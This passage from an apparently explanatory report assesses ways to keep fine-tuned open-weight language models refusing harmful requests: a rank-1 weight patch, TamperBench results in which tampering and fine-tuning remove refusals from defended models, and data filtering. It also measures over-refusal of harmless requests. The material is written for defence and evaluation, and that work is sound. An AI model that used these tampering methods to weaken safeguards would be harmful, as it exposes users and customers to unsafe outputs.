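The expression vᵀW picks out the part of the matrix that writes along v, and λ sets how much to strengthen it. With λ at 0.2, the value for the smaller models, a signal of 5 along v becomes 6, and signals at right angles to v stay the same. A fine-tuned model whose matrices are still close to the original's should respond to this change in nearly the same way.

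Since ΔW is one column multiplied by one row, it has the form of a rank-1 LoRA adapter. A company can therefore load it beside the fine-tuned model and remove it if the results are bad. It also needs only one patch for all models derived from the same original. For the smaller models, finding the directions took a minute or two on a single graphics card and required no training.

The next table shows how many points the patch changed the fine-tuned models' average scores by on the audit's four measures. Higher is better on all four, and *Excess* measures willingness to answer harmless requests.

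| Family | Safety | Cyber | Excess | General | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

The small Llama models had lost 4.9 points of Safety on average, so the patch recovered

8.5 / 4.9 = 173%

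of the loss and left them safer than the original. That percentage sounds better than the result is. The patched models scored 59.3 out of 100, which means they still complied with about 41% of the harmful requests on an average test, down from 49%. Over all four measures, the patch recovered only about 55% of the loss.

On the small Qwen models, the patch mostly addressed the wrong problem. Their Safety hadn't fallen on average, but they had begun to refuse far more harmless requests, and the patch slightly increased those refusals. A variant that applied a single direction from one middle layer throughout the model raised their Cyber score by 26.8 points and lowered Excess by 21.8. A company with an overcautious model would be better off without either version.

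Three of the eight small Llama models (the coding, cyber threat assessment and step-by-step instruction models) got slightly worse overall, which can't be seen from the averages. Han and Takahashi reversed this for the instruction model by calculating the directions from ordinary Alpaca requests instead of their original harmless set, turning a 1.8-point loss into a 0.5-point gain. The choice of harmless examples therefore seems to matter a good deal, and an operator wouldn't know in advance which ones to use.

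Two older patches did about as well or worse on the same models. RESTA, which adds a ready-made set of weight changes, produced the same average gain of 2.3 points and made the models slightly more willing to answer harmless requests. SafetyLock, which adjusts activations while the model runs, raised Safety by 5.8 points but lowered Excess by 13.8 points.

Han and Takahashi acknowledge several limits. They found the directions using requests from the same public collections they used for testing, though never the same requests, so the patch may do worse on unfamiliar ones. Relying on only one of their three AI judges could turn a measured Safety gain into a loss. Some verdicts changed from compliance to refusal even though both answers began almost identically. They didn't test the patch against people actively trying to get around it. They also warn that such patches could be misused to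 weaken refusals, and plan a controlled release.

They advise measuring a model with and without the patch before deciding whether to use it. For the claims team, retraining with replay seems the better first choice, since the letters exist and the job takes an afternoon. The patch makes more sense as a stopgap, or for a model whose training data nobody has. If the approved original model, given good instructions, can do everything a downloaded adapter does, deleting the adapter is simpler than repairing it.

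### Safeguards built in before release

Developers can also try to make refusals survive fine-tuning they will never see. For example, some train the model against simulated tampering before release.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well 21 open-weight models with up to about eight billion weights keep refusing harmful requests after being modified. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added different defenses. The team modified every model in nine ways, from fine-tuning on harmless data to deliberate attacks, and tried 40 settings for each. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more specific and convincing answers. To exclude models that the changes had broken, they counted only versions that lost no more than 10% of their score on a test of general knowledge.

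The most harmful version of every model scored above 0.74, including the five with added defenses. In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Hossain said current defenses "don't yet appear strong enough to guarantee" that a released model stays safe after modification. He added that governments need more rigorous assessment when they buy AI models.

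These are worst cases, found by searching for the settings that did the most harm. A defense that fails against a determined attacker might still protect a claims team that isn't trying to defeat it, and the 0.74 doesn't show whether it would. One reason for caution is a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, which found that inventors of such defenses often report resistance to thousands of harmful training steps, while outside testers put the best at several hundred. The claims team's job would take 1,250 steps with 16 letters in each, although a step on ordinary letters should do far less damage than a harmful one.

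Companies can rarely look up how a model behaves after modification. According to Casper and colleagues, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported harmful fine-tuning tests before release. They also conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning take more work. Accidental changes are a smaller threat, and developers could reasonably test for them separately.

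Another approach is to leave dangerous material out of training, so that the model has less to reveal if its refusals fail. Casper and colleagues report that this has substantially reduced models' knowledge of subjects related to biological weapons. In one case, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. OpenAI's attempt with gpt-oss, however, was ineffective. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that filtering may add little or no resistance to later fine-tuning, because an unfiltered model can show the same apparent resistance.

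Filtering seems to work for whole fields of technical knowledge but not for tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. This limits its value to the insurer, because a model can send a medical file to the wrong person without any dangerous knowledge, and no developer can filter out the insurer's own records.

Moonshot AI recently used a form of this approach on Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about three trillion weights. The company removed hacking data before releasing the weights, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot also described how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, in an account that Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) calls unusually frank for a product launch.

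The removal probably had a limited effect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the removal presumably affected only the later training and not what K3 had already learned. Moonshot was also working to improve the model's ordinary programming, which uses the same skills as hacking. Casper and colleagues list such overlapping skills among the open problems for data filtering.

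Built-in safeguards are so far the weakest of these protections, but unlike the others, they can work on a model the insurer doesn't know about. Hossain and colleagues point out that repairs during or after fine-tuning require central control over the process, which the developer of an open-weight model doesn't have. The insurer could exercise that control over its own staff, but somebody has to find the claims team's adapter before anyone can filter its letters, retrain it with safety examples or load a patch. A safeguard in the original weights is already there when staff download the model, and whatever part of it survives fine-tuning still protects the insurer's customers.
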